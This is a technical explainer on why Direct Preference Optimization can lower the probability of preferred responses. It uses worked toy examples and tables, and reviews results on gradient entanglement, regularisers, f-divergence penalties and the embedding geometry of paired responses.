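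Separate parameters are a strong assumption, since a neural network uses the same weights for every response. Fisch and colleagues defend it by pointing out that models have billions of parameters and each pair has only one or a few labels. Even under this assumption, training doesn't have to end at a bad minimiser. A model could have one free logit per response (the score that the softmax turns into a probability) and start at the reference model. Gradient descent on one pair would then raise the preferred logit, lower the rejected logit by the same amount and leave the rest alone, because the difference between two log-probabilities is the difference between their logits. In the toy example, the preferred response's probability climbs from 0.10 towards 1. Degenerate minimisers make displacement possible, but it only happens if updates to different responses interact in a way that pushes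 the model towards those minimisers.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, use a similar example to compare DPO with RLHF. (PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is the reinforcement learning algorithm they use for RLHF.) They prove that any policy RLHF can reach with a reward model fitted to the data also minimises the DPO loss. To show that the reverse is false, they take three responses with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and a dataset that compares only the first two. If the model gives the preferred response probability $a$ and the rejected one $b$, the DPO loss is $\log\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big)$, which is lowest whenever $b = 0$. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) therefore minimises the loss, although the reference model never produces the third response. RLHF cannot reach this policy, because its solution multiplies each reference probability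 by a factor, which leaves the third response at zero.

The counterexample depends on that zero. A reward model fitted to the same pair can give the third response an arbitrarily high score, and because a softmax model gives every response some probability, RLHF can then end at the same bad policy. DPO and RLHF therefore allow the same solutions when the reward model is unrestricted. Any advantage for RLHF must come from how real reward models generalise and from applying the KL penalty to sampled responses. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues with eight prompts and eight responses, the learned reward model and DPO both favoured some responses outside the dataset. DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses unlikely.

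### Splitting the loss in two

Guo and colleagues locate the missing information more precisely. Take two responses, let $p$ be the probability that the first beats the second, and let $m$ be the first's implicit reward minus the second's. The average loss over labels is

$$-p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-m) = -\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\, m + \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{B}(\tfrac{1}{2}) \,\|\, \mathcal{B}(\sigma(m))\big) + \log 2$$

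Here $\mathcal{B}(q)$ is the Bernoulli distribution with success probability $q$. The step uses only the identity $\log \sigma(m) - \log \sigma(-m) = m$. The first term improves as the model ranks the better response higher, and the second penalises any predicted preference probability other than $1/2$.

Now draw both responses from a distribution $\mu$ and average over pairs. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, Guo and colleagues show that this population version of the DPO loss has the same gradient as

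$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[s(y) \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \mu}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{B}(\tfrac{1}{2}) \,\|\, \mathcal{B}(\sigma(\hat r(y_1) - \hat r(y_2)))\big)\Big]$$

where $s(y)$ is the probability that $y$ beats another response drawn from $\mu$, minus one half. The first term raises the log-probability of responses that win more than half the time and lowers that of the others. The second is a regulariser, which pulls all the implicit rewards towards one another. If $\mu$ covers every response, the regulariser is zero only when the model equals the reference model.

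Estimating both terms from labelled pairs gives ordinary DPO again. With one pair, the regulariser then compares the preferred and rejected responses only with each other, and Guo and colleagues attribute the underdetermination to this. Shifting both log-probabilities by the same amount doesn't change the first term either, because the scores $s(y)$ average to zero. Guo and colleagues describe this term as acting on absolute log-probabilities, which is true only for each response taken alone. Only comparisons with unseen responses can fix the common level of the two log-probabilities.

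The regulariser contains no preference labels, so in theory we can keep it whole. Guo and colleagues study a loss that estimates the first term from the dataset and keeps the full regulariser, with a weight $\alpha > 0$. Write $\hat\mu$ for the distribution of responses in the dataset and $\hat s$ for the scores computed from it. Their Theorem 3.2 concerns the optimal policy $\pi^*$, if one exists, when $\mu$ gives every response some probability. With $\hat r^*$ for the implicit reward under $\pi^*$, every response $y$ satisfies

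$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[\sigma\big(\hat r^*(y) - \hat r^*(y')\big)\big] = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\hat\mu(y)\, \hat s(y)}{\alpha\, \mu(y)}$$

The left side is the model's prediction of how often $y$ beats a random response. The observed score on the right moves this prediction away from one half, and has a larger effect when $\alpha$ is small or when $y$ is more common in the data than under $\mu$.

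For a response that nobody labelled, the right side is one half. Since $\sigma$ is an increasing function, only one value of $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ makes the left side one half, so every unlabelled response has the same ratio, $C$. Corollary 3.3 states the three cases:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \;\begin{cases} = C & \text{if } y \text{ is unlabelled or } \hat s(y) = 0 \\ > C & \text{if } y \text{ is labelled and } \hat s(y) > 0 \\ < C & \text{if } y \text{ is labelled and } \hat s(y) < 0 \end{cases}$$

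With one pair per prompt, this rules out displacement at the optimum. If $C$ is at least 1, the preferred response has a ratio above 1 and has gained probability. If $C$ is below 1, the rejected response and all the unlabelled ones have lost probability, so the preferred response must have gained it. In the toy example, take $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 2.41$, and let $\mu$ give one third of its weight each to the preferred response, the rejected response and everything else combined. The optimal policy then gives probability 0.19 to the preferred response, 0.05 to the rejected one and 0.76 to the rest, with $C$ about 0.95.

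The full regulariser covers every possible response, so nobody can compute it directly. PRO, the training method that Guo and colleagues build on this result, treats all unlabelled responses as a single one. There may also be no optimum if $\alpha$ is too small, because pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero can keep improving the first term faster than the regulariser grows.

### A penalty on seen responses only

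*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* starts from the RLHF goal instead of the loss. Let $S_x$ be the set of responses to prompt $x$ that occur in the data, usually two. The paper considers a version of the goal that penalises changes only within this set:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \sum_{y \in S_x} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right), \qquad f(t) = t \log t$$

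If the sum ran over all responses, the penalty would be the usual KL divergence. With the restricted sum, the model can move probability to unseen text at no cost, which nobody would want. Yet this goal leads to the same DPO loss. At an optimum, moving a little probability from one seen response to the other can't improve the objective, so

$$r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) = \beta f'\left(\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}\right) - \beta f'\left(\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

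This reward difference is all that the derivation of DPO needs, and it doesn't involve the penalty on any other response.

If some unseen response has a reward at least as high as every seen response's, then every optimum of the restricted problem gives each seen response, including the preferred one, at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its reference probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* credits an earlier result of this kind for DPO to *C2-DPO* (2025) and extends it to other choices of $f$.

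The function $t \log t$ is lowest at $t = 1/e$. Suppose a policy gives a seen response more than $1/e$ of its reference probability. Moving the excess to the best unseen response lowers the penalty on the seen response without lowering the average reward, and the unseen response carries no penalty. The original policy was therefore not optimal.

The paper also solves the problem exactly. As long as the resulting probabilities of the seen responses sum to less than one, each of them gets

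$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta} - 1\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward of any unseen response, and everything left over goes to the unseen responses with that reward. In the toy example, let the preferred response's reward be $\log 3$ above the rejected one's, with $\beta = 1$. The solution then depends on how good the best unseen response is:

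| Best unseen reward, compared with the preferred response | Preferred | Rejected | All others | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.405 lower (outcome A) | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.800 | 0.288 |
| Equal | 0.037 | 0.012 | 0.951 | 0.288 |
| 2.507 higher (outcome B) | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.996 | 0.288 |

This result therefore depends heavily on the assumption about unseen rewards. The paper calls the assumption mild because nearly all possible text lies outside $S_x$. That seems right if the reward measures true quality, since an annotator's favourite of two answers is rarely the best answer anyone could write. A weaker assumption is enough for the preferred response to lose some probability, because the formula implies a loss whenever $r_{\max}$ is above $r(x,y^+) - \beta$.

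The argument is weaker when extended from the restricted problem to actual DPO training. The data contain no direct comparisons involving unseen responses, and all three rows of the table have the same loss. The ordinary RLHF objective also leads to this loss, but its solution needn't lower the preferred response's probability. The figure of $1/e$ therefore describes one family of minimisers and doesn't predict how far that probability will fall in a real run.

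The argument suggests a way to choose the penalty. For a general $f$ with its unique minimum at $c$, where $0 < c \le 1$, the bound becomes $c$ times the reference probability. The paper therefore calls $f$ displacement-resistant if its minimum is at 1 or above. The substitution into Bradley–Terry also requires the optimum to give every response nonzero probability. If the slope of $f$ has a limit at zero, this holds exactly when that limit is $-\infty$, whether or not $f$ is convex. A minimum at 1 removes only the forced drop, so preferred responses can still lose probability. The paper proves that its condition is necessary to prevent this, but leaves open what would be sufficient. Under the paper's own method, SquaredPO, which uses $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, preferred responses still lost probability, though less than under DPO.

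### When the average has to fall

Rafailov and colleagues argue that a fall in the preferred response's probability is normal, but their argument doesn't depend on the DPO loss. It uses the identity that the average implicit reward over the reference model's samples equals $-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which holds for any model, however it was trained. Both toy outcomes satisfy this identity. If the other responses keep their relative proportions, the average is −0.03 in outcome A and −0.64 in outcome B, yet the preferred response gained probability in A.

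If SFT has made the preferred responses typical samples from the reference model, their average falls even at an ideal optimum. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the minimiser for preferred and rejected responses drawn independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

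The formula does not apply to responses that neither distribution covers, so it describes datasets with far more than one pair per prompt. Suppose there are three possible responses, with $\pi_w = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and $\pi_l = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4)$, and SFT has made the reference model equal to $\pi_w$. With $\beta = 1$, the minimiser is about (0.79, 0.20, 0.02). The most common preferred response gains probability, but the average log-probability of preferred responses falls by 0.14 because the losses on the two rarer responses outweigh that gain.

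If the rejected responses instead come from the reference model and the preferred ones come from a better distribution $\pi_w$, the same formula with $\beta = 1$ gives $\pi_{\text{DPO}} = \pi_w$. The average log ratio of the preferred responses is then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is never negative, so they become more likely on average.

Even after SFT on the preferred responses, the match is only approximate, because the identity applies to fresh samples and the training set is a fixed list of texts. A model can raise the probability of every text on that list while the average probability of fresh samples falls, as would happen with continued SFT on the list. The argument is therefore stronger for held-out preferred responses than for those in the training data.

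A third case is common in practice. Developers sample both responses from the reference model and then label the better one as preferred. The preferred response is the winner of two draws, so it isn't a typical sample, but the two responses taken together are. The averages of their implicit rewards add up to $-2\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ and differ by the average margin, which gives

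$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x, y^+)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}[\text{margin}] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

On fresh pairs of this kind, the average log-probability of preferred responses falls only if the model has moved far enough from the reference that $2\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ exceeds the average margin.

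## Why does a training step lower the preferred response?

A language model computes every probability from the same weights, so any change that makes the rejected response less likely also affects the preferred response. When the two are alike, the change often makes the preferred one less likely too. A model with one free logit per response would instead raise the probability of the preferred response and lower that of the rejected one, so it would never reach outcome B.

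### One gradient step

Write $g^+ = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$ and $g^- = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$. Each is a vector with one entry per parameter, pointing in the direction that raises that response's log-probability fastest. One DPO step of size $\eta$ on a single pair moves the parameters by $C(g^+ - g^-)$, where $C = \eta\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$ is positive. For a small step, a log-probability changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with this move:

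$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \approx C\big(\|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^- \rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) \approx C\big(\langle g^+, g^- \rangle - \|g^-\|^2\big)$$

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) derives these equations and calls the effect gradient entanglement, because the change in each response's log-probability depends on the gradient of the other. Subtracting the second line from the first gives $C\|g^+ - g^-\|^2$, which is never negative. To this approximation, a step widens the gap between the two log-probabilities unless the two gradients are equal, whether each log-probability rises or falls.

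Suppose the squared norms are 1 for the preferred response and 4 for the rejected one, the inner product is 1.5, and $C = 1$. The preferred log-probability changes by $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ and the rejected one by $1.5 - 4 = -2.5$. The gap grows by 2 while both responses become less likely. There are three possible outcomes:

| Inner product | Preferred | Rejected | Example: squared norms, inner product | Changes |
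|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below both squared norms | Rises | Falls | 1 and 4, 0.5 | +0.5 and −3.5 |
| Above the preferred squared norm, below the rejected | Falls | Falls further | 1 and 4, 1.5 | −0.5 and −2.5 |
| Above the rejected squared norm, below the preferred | Rises further | Rises | 4 and 1, 1.5 | +2.5 and +0.5 |

The inner product equals $\rho\,\|g^+\|\,\|g^-\|$, where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so the preferred response's probability falls exactly when $\rho\,\|g^-\| > \|g^+\|$. Since $\rho \le 1$, this can happen only if the rejected gradient has the larger norm, even when the two gradients point in the same direction.

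Yuan and colleagues report that it often is. Part of the reason is that unlikely tokens have larger gradients. For a token with probability $p$, the absolute values of the entries in the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the logits sum to $2(1-p)$, as *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) points out. This sum is 0.02 for a token with probability 0.99 and 1.6 for one with probability 0.2. As training makes the rejected tokens less likely, their gradients grow, which strengthens the pull on the preferred response. The factor $C$ works against this because it shrinks as the margin widens.

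### Two single tokens

The simplest case has two one-token responses and logits that training can adjust freely. Let $p^+$ and $p^-$ be the probabilities of the preferred and rejected tokens. As with the free logits of the previous section, a step moves only these two tokens' logits, by +1 and −1 per unit of $C$. The derivative of a token's log-probability is $1 - p$ with respect to its own logit, and minus the other token's probability with respect to any other logit, so the log-probabilities change by

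$$\Delta \log p^+ \approx (1 - p^+)(+1) + (-p^-)(-1) = 1 - p^+ + p^-$$

$$\Delta \log p^- \approx (-p^+)(+1) + (1 - p^-)(-1) = -(1 + p^+ - p^-)$$

Every other token changes by $p^- - p^+$. With $p^+ = 0.3$ and $p^- = 0.1$, the preferred token gains 0.8, the rejected one loses 1.2 and each of the others loses 0.2. The preferred token can't fall in this setting. (The main text of Yuan and colleagues has the signs of the two probabilities the other way round, but the derivation in their appendix agrees with the formula above. The appendix must be right, because a preferred token with probability near 1 has almost no room to rise.)

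Yuan and colleagues also prove a version for a network in which only the output layer learns. The hidden state $h$, the vector from which that layer computes the logits, stays fixed. If the model spreads its probability evenly over $M$ tokens, the inner product of the two gradients is $-\|h\|^2/M$, and each gradient's squared norm is $(M-1)\|h\|^2/M$. A negative inner product always pushes the preferred token's probability up, so that probability rises in this case too. Razin and colleagues nevertheless produced displacement with one-token responses. When the full network trains, the hidden states also change, and the result depends on the geometry of the tokens' output vectors.

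### Shared text after the first difference

Real responses have many tokens, and the two responses in a pair often share most of them. Theorem 3 of Yuan and colleagues covers two responses of equal length that differ at a single position. It again uses adjustable logits, but one update to the logits at a given position applies to both responses. The result depends on this assumption, which crudely approximates shared weights.

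Before the differing position, both responses have the same tokens after the same text, so their gradients cancel and nothing changes. *TAB-PO* (2026) notes that this is a drawback for structured outputs such as database records, because if the model gives one of these shared tokens a low probability, DPO does not directly raise it. At the differing position, the preferred token gains $1 - p^+ + p^-$, as in the single-token case.

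After it, the tokens are the same but the text before them isn't. Let the next shared token have probability $q^+$ in the preferred response and $q^-$ in the rejected one, and let a single alternative token take the remaining probability. The preferred response's gradient raises the shared token's logit by $1 - q^+$, while the rejected response's gradient lowers it by $1 - q^-$. The net changes in log-probability are

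$$\Delta \log q^+ \approx 2(1 - q^+)(q^- - q^+), \qquad \Delta \log q^- \approx 2(1 - q^-)(q^- - q^+)$$

If $q^+ = 0.9$ and $q^- = 0.6$, the shared token loses 0.06 in the preferred response and 0.24 in the rejected one. This is the second row of the table of outcomes, with squared norms of 0.02 and 0.32 and an inner product of 0.08. The model is more confident of the token in the preferred response than in the rejected one, so the upward push is only a quarter as strong as the downward push. A loss of 0.06 is small, but it adds up as the shared ending gets longer, and 17 such tokens outweigh a gain of 1 at the differing position.

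Whether the two responses become more or less likely depends on an assumption that Yuan and colleagues take from *Smaug*. They assume that the shared token is at least as likely after the preferred text as after the rejected text, and that every other token is at most as likely. This is plausible when the rejected response contains a mistake that makes the rest of the sentence surprising. If the shared token's probability were instead 0.6 after the preferred text and 0.9 after the rejected text, the same formulas would give gains of 0.24 for the preferred response and 0.06 for the rejected one.

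Tokens before the point where the two responses differ can also lose probability. When an update to the output layer raises the preferred token's probability at one position, it also raises that token's probability at earlier positions with similar hidden states, which may lower the probability of the correct tokens there. Yuan and colleagues show that even if two responses differ only in their last token, the probability of the whole preferred response can fall when these earlier losses exceed the gain at the end. This is more likely when the responses share a long beginning.

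### A test with four response formats

To test this account, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on a set of tweets labelled as positive or negative, then trained it with DPO. The preferred response gave the correct label and the rejected response the opposite one. They wrote the responses in four formats, which for a positive tweet were:

| Format | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| Single token | Positive. |
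| Short suffix | Positive sentiment. |
| Long suffix | Positive sentiment based on my judgement. |
| Prefix and suffix | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement. |

The preferred response gained probability only in the single-token format, and it lost more with the long suffix than with the short one. The cosine between the two gradients soon became negative in the single-token format, but it was positive with a suffix and higher with the long suffix. In one prefix-and-suffix pair, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while the gradients for some of the identical tokens had a cosine close to 1.

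These results fit the shared-text explanation well, but they don't fit the exact condition. With both suffixes, the inner product stayed below the preferred squared norm, so the preferred response's probability should have risen, but it fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation was too inaccurate. The mismatch may also arise because the condition covers one pair at a time, while a training step usually averages over several. In this dataset the preferred response to one tweet is the rejected response to another, so the pairs in a batch can easily interfere with each other. Nobody has tested which explanation is right. The experiment supports the claim that similar gradients make the fall worse more strongly than it supports using the inequality to predict when the fall starts.

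### Longer and messier pairs

Real preference pairs rarely differ by only one word, but their responses share many frequent tokens, usually at different positions. In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that just 69 token types made up 55.1% of all response tokens in HH-RLHF and 85.9% of the tokens shared within pairs. Such frequent tokens are mostly function words, punctuation and formatting. Leaving them out of the DPO score lowered the cosine similarity between the preferred and rejected gradients at every checkpoint measured.

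The frequent tokens also carry little information about which response is better. A separate reward model matched the human labels 67.8% of the time on complete responses, 61.4% with the frequent tokens removed, and 51.7% with only the frequent tokens, which is barely better than chance. Much of the overlap between the gradients therefore comes from text that does little to distinguish the responses. But a lower cosine doesn't guarantee that the preferred response's probability rises, because the gradients' norms also matter.

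Dutulescu and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B using DPO with a weaker penalty on the rejected tokens whose gradients aligned most with either the preferred response's gradient or the average gradient of all preferred responses in the dataset. They measured alignment by the inner product. At the common setting of $\beta = 0.1$, the change made little difference, averaging 42.0 on 11 benchmarks against 41.0 for plain DPO. At $\beta = 0.002$, which lets the model move much further from the reference, plain DPO lost almost all of its performance, while the weighted version averaged 47.8. Random or uniform weights with the same mean did worse, so the gain isn't only due to a smaller total penalty. Benchmark scores are indirect evidence about log-probabilities, but the result suggests that penalising the aligned tokens causes much of the damage when $\beta$ is low.

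A few outlier tokens account for a large part of the fall, whereas the toy calculation might suggest a small, even loss on every shared token. When Im and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback, most tokens changed by less than 2.5 units of log-probability in either direction, but the largest drop within a response was typically about 10 units.

Im and colleagues suggest that these are tokens with very low probability. They argue that the gradients of such tokens dominate because the gradient of $\log \pi$ is $\nabla \pi / \pi$. This argument overstates the effect, since $\nabla \pi$ also shrinks as $\pi$ does. By the $2(1-p)$ formula, a token with probability $10^{-7}$ has only twice the logit gradient of a token with probability 0.5. But it has 100 times the gradient of a token with probability 0.99, so unlikely tokens can still dominate in fluent text, where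 the model predicts most tokens confidently.

### How other losses weight the two responses

DPO gives the two gradients equal weight. Other losses use the same two gradients with different weights, so a step moves the parameters in the direction $d_w g^+ - d_l g^-$ (the letters stand for winner and loser). The changes become

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \approx \eta\big(d_w \|g^+\|^2 - d_l \langle g^+, g^- \rangle\big)$$

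$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) \approx \eta\big(d_w \langle g^+, g^- \rangle - d_l \|g^-\|^2\big)$$

In the example with squared norms of 1 and 4 and an inner product of 1.5, let $\eta = d_l = 1$. With $d_w = 1$, as in DPO, the log-probabilities of both responses fall. With $d_w = 2$, the preferred response gains 0.5 and the rejected one loses 1. With $d_w = 3$, both rise, the preferred response by 1.5 and the rejected one by 0.5. Raising the ratio $d_w/d_l$ protects the preferred response but makes the rejected one harder to suppress.

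Yuan and colleagues compared losses on the TL;DR dataset of Reddit summaries, using Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They trained each model for one pass without SFT beforehand and tracked log-probabilities on held-out pairs. In both models and under every loss, the preferred and rejected log-probabilities tended to rise and fall together from step to step, which is what entanglement predicts. The overall trend for the preferred response depended on the loss:

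| Loss | Main difference from DPO | $d_w/d_l$ | Preferred response, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 1 | Fell |
| R-DPO | Corrects the margin for length | 1 | Fell |
| SimPO | Averages log-probability over tokens, no reference model | Rejected length ÷ preferred length | Fell (average per token) |
| SPPO | Gives each response its own target | Above 1 | Rose |
| CPO, SLiC-HF | Add a likelihood term for the preferred response | Above 1 | Rose |
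| DPOP | Adds a penalty if the preferred response falls below its reference probability | Above 1 when the penalty applies | Rose |

SPPO pulls the preferred log-probability towards a large positive number, $1/\beta$, and the rejected one towards $-1/\beta$. The first target is unreachable because a log-probability can't be positive, but the targets still determine how strongly each response is weighted in the gradient. The preferred response's weight is proportional to $1/\beta - \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$, and the rejected response's to $1/\beta + \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$. If $1/\beta$ is 1,000 and both log-probabilities are −100, the ratio of preferred to rejected weight is 1,100/900, or 1.22. If both fall to −200, the ratio rises to 1.5, so the update favours raising the preferred response more strongly as its probability declines. On Mistral 7B, SPPO raised the probability of the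 preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one.

SimPO's ratio depends only on the lengths of the two responses. If the rejected response is twice as long as the preferred one, the ratio is 2, which helps if the rejected response's gradient is larger because of its extra length. When the lengths are equal, the ratio is 1 and SimPO protects the preferred response no more than DPO does.

A likelihood term adds a constant $\lambda$ to $d_w$ and nothing to $d_l$. In CPO, $d_w = \beta\sigma(-\beta m) + \lambda$ and $d_l = \beta\sigma(-\beta m)$, where $m$ is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$ and equally likely responses, the weights are 1.05 and 0.05, a ratio of 21. As $m$ grows, $d_l$ approaches zero and CPO becomes SFT on the preferred responses. The probability of the preferred response is then very likely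 to rise, and that of the rejected response may well rise too.

These losses differ in more than the ratio, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. *Gradient-Gated DPO* comes closer by changing only the rejected term. Standard DPO on HH-RLHF lowered Pythia-410M's log-probability by 11.90 on preferred responses and 26.35 on rejected ones. The gated version multiplies the rejected response's log ratio by a factor that shrinks once that response is unlikely, which reduces $d_l$. It raised the log-probability of preferred responses by 1.17. The gate also slows the decline of $C$, so the test doesn't fully isolate the rejected term, but the change from a fall to a rise is strong evidence that this term was causing the fall.

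The ratio of the weights helps determine whether a step lowers the preferred response, and their overall size determines how far. IPO has a ratio of 1, like DPO, but both of its weights shrink to zero as the margin approaches a target. In the same setting, its preferred responses lost only 0.95.

### The disentanglement band

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, turned the two conditions into a range for the ratio. They also extended the analysis to losses with a separate term for each response. Let $R = \|g^-\|/\|g^+\|$, and suppose that $\rho$ and both weights are positive, which is typical in fine-tuning. The preferred response holds steady or rises, and the rejected one holds steady or falls, when

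$$\rho R \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{R}{\rho}$$

They call this range the disentanglement band. Below it both responses fall, and above it both rise. On a log scale the band has width $2|\log \rho|$ and is centred on $R$, so it narrows as the gradients become more alike. Here it is for a rejected gradient twice as large as the preferred one:

| Cosine $\rho$ | Band for $d_w/d_l$ when $R = 2$ | Contains DPO's ratio of 1? |
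|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 to 10.0 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 1.50 to 2.67 | No |
| 0.95 | 1.90 to 2.11 | No |

At a cosine of 0.95, almost any fixed ratio will fall outside the band. $R$ and $\rho$ also change from step to step, so a ratio that works for one batch may fail on the next.

Chen, Wu and colleagues tracked the band during training on Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. On Pythia-410M, DPO and IPO repeatedly dropped below it, and both responses lost probability. CPO often reached or passed the upper edge, and both responses gained probability. DIL-BCE mostly stayed inside, keeping the preferred response likely while the rejected one became less likely. Its weights on the preferred and rejected responses are $\sigma(-u^+)$ and $\sigma(u^-)$, where $u^+$ and $u^-$ are the responses' log ratios to the reference model. The weights start out equal, so DIL-BCE, like NCA, first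 moves in the same direction as DPO and may enter the band only after the preferred response has begun to lose probability. If both log ratios fall to −2, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12, a ratio of 7.4.

Using separate terms for the two responses doesn't guarantee a ratio inside the band, though. DDRO uses separate terms, but on Pythia-2.8B its ratio could lie well outside the band, and its log-probabilities didn't follow the intended pattern. The ratio during training was therefore a better guide to how the log-probabilities would change than the type of loss was.

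The band follows algebraically from the first-order equations, so its agreement with the trajectories mainly confirms that those equations are accurate enough to be useful, and isn't independent evidence of a cause. Changing the ratio is a more informative test. When the researchers rescaled the two weights to keep the ratio near the centre of the band (a method they call reward calibration), preferred responses kept more of their probability in most runs. Even then, CPO on Mistral-7B had short stretches in which both responses became less likely while the ratio was mostly inside the band. The theorem assumes infinitely small steps along the plain gradient, while these runs used the AdamW optimiser, which takes finite steps and rescales each parameter's update.

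## Which pairs of responses cause the largest drop?

The largest drops come from pairs whose two responses the model represents similarly, especially when the rejected response is longer. This is consistent with the gradient condition, under which the preferred response loses probability when $\langle g^+, g^- \rangle$ exceeds $\|g^+\|^2$. But a gradient has billions of entries, and it's hard to tell from the condition which properties of two texts make their gradients overlap. Razin and colleagues rewrote the condition in terms of the model's internal vectors and derived a score that ranks pairs by expected drop.

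### Hidden embeddings and unembeddings

A language model predicts the next token in two steps. The network first converts the text so far, $x$, into a vector $h_x$, its hidden embedding (the hidden state of the previous section). The output layer then computes a logit for each token $z$ in the vocabulary by taking the inner product $\langle W_z, h_x \rangle$. The vector $W_z$ is the token's unembedding, and it does not depend on the text. A token is therefore likely when its unembedding points in roughly the same direction as the hidden embedding.

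In a real network, all the weights below the output layer determine the hidden embeddings, so one change to those weights moves the embeddings of many texts at once. This is very hard to analyse, so Razin and colleagues assume that each possible text has its own hidden embedding that training can adjust directly. This simplification is called the unconstrained features model, and theorists have used it on other questions about deep learning. It leaves out interference between responses through the lower layers but keeps interference through the unembeddings, which all texts still share. The analysis also assumes infinitely small gradient steps.

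### One-token responses

Take one pair of single tokens with probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ and unembeddings $W_+$ and $W_-$. Let $\bar W = \sum_z p_z W_z$ be the average of all unembeddings, weighted by probability. Their proof then gives

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log p^+ = C\Big[(1 - p^+ + p^-)\,\|h_x\|^2 + \langle W_+ - \bar W,\; W_+ - W_- \rangle\Big]$$

where $C$ is a positive factor that depends on the loss. The part with $\|h_x\|^2$ comes from training the unembeddings. It is never negative, and apart from $\|h_x\|^2$ it is the same expression as for free logits. The inner product comes from moving the hidden embedding, and it can be negative.

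A preferred token always gains probability when its logit can be adjusted directly or when only the output layer is trained, but it can lose probability in a real model, because training updates different parameters in each case. Razin and colleagues prove separately that the preferred token's probability never falls if $h_x$ stays frozen.

Their Theorem 1 multiplies out the inner product and isolates what pushes the preferred token down. Its log-probability changes more negatively the larger this quantity is:

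$$\langle W_+, W_- \rangle + \sum_{z \ne y^+,\, y^-} p_z\, \langle W_z,\; W_+ - W_- \rangle$$

Here $\langle W_+, W_- \rangle$ measures how similar the two tokens' unembeddings are. To separate the tokens, training moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_+ - W_-$. If the unembeddings are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the move may raise the preferred token's logit only slightly. The sum measures how much the same move raises the logits of other tokens, giving more weight to more probable ones. The full theorem also contains squared lengths of the vectors, which raise the preferred token's probability, so a large value of the expression above makes a drop more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

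A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to produce a fall. Let the unembeddings be $(2,1)$ for the preferred token, $(3,0)$ for the rejected one and $(-2,1)$ for the third, and let $h_x = (0,1)$. The logits are 1, 0 and 1, and the probabilities 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The table gives the rate of change of each log-probability with $C = 1$:

| What training can move | Preferred | Rejected | Third token |
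|---|---|---|---|
| Unembeddings only | +0.73 | −1.27 | −0.27 |
| Hidden embedding only | −1.38 | −3.38 | +2.62 |
| Both | −0.65 | −4.65 | +2.35 |

The gap between the preferred and rejected tokens widens in every row, but the preferred token gains probability only when the hidden embedding stays fixed. The hidden embedding moves in the direction $(2,1) - (3,0) = (-1,1)$. Moving it by $(-1,1)$ changes the preferred token's logit by −1, the rejected token's by −3 and the third token's by +3, so probability shifts to the third token, which was not part of the comparison.

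### Longer responses

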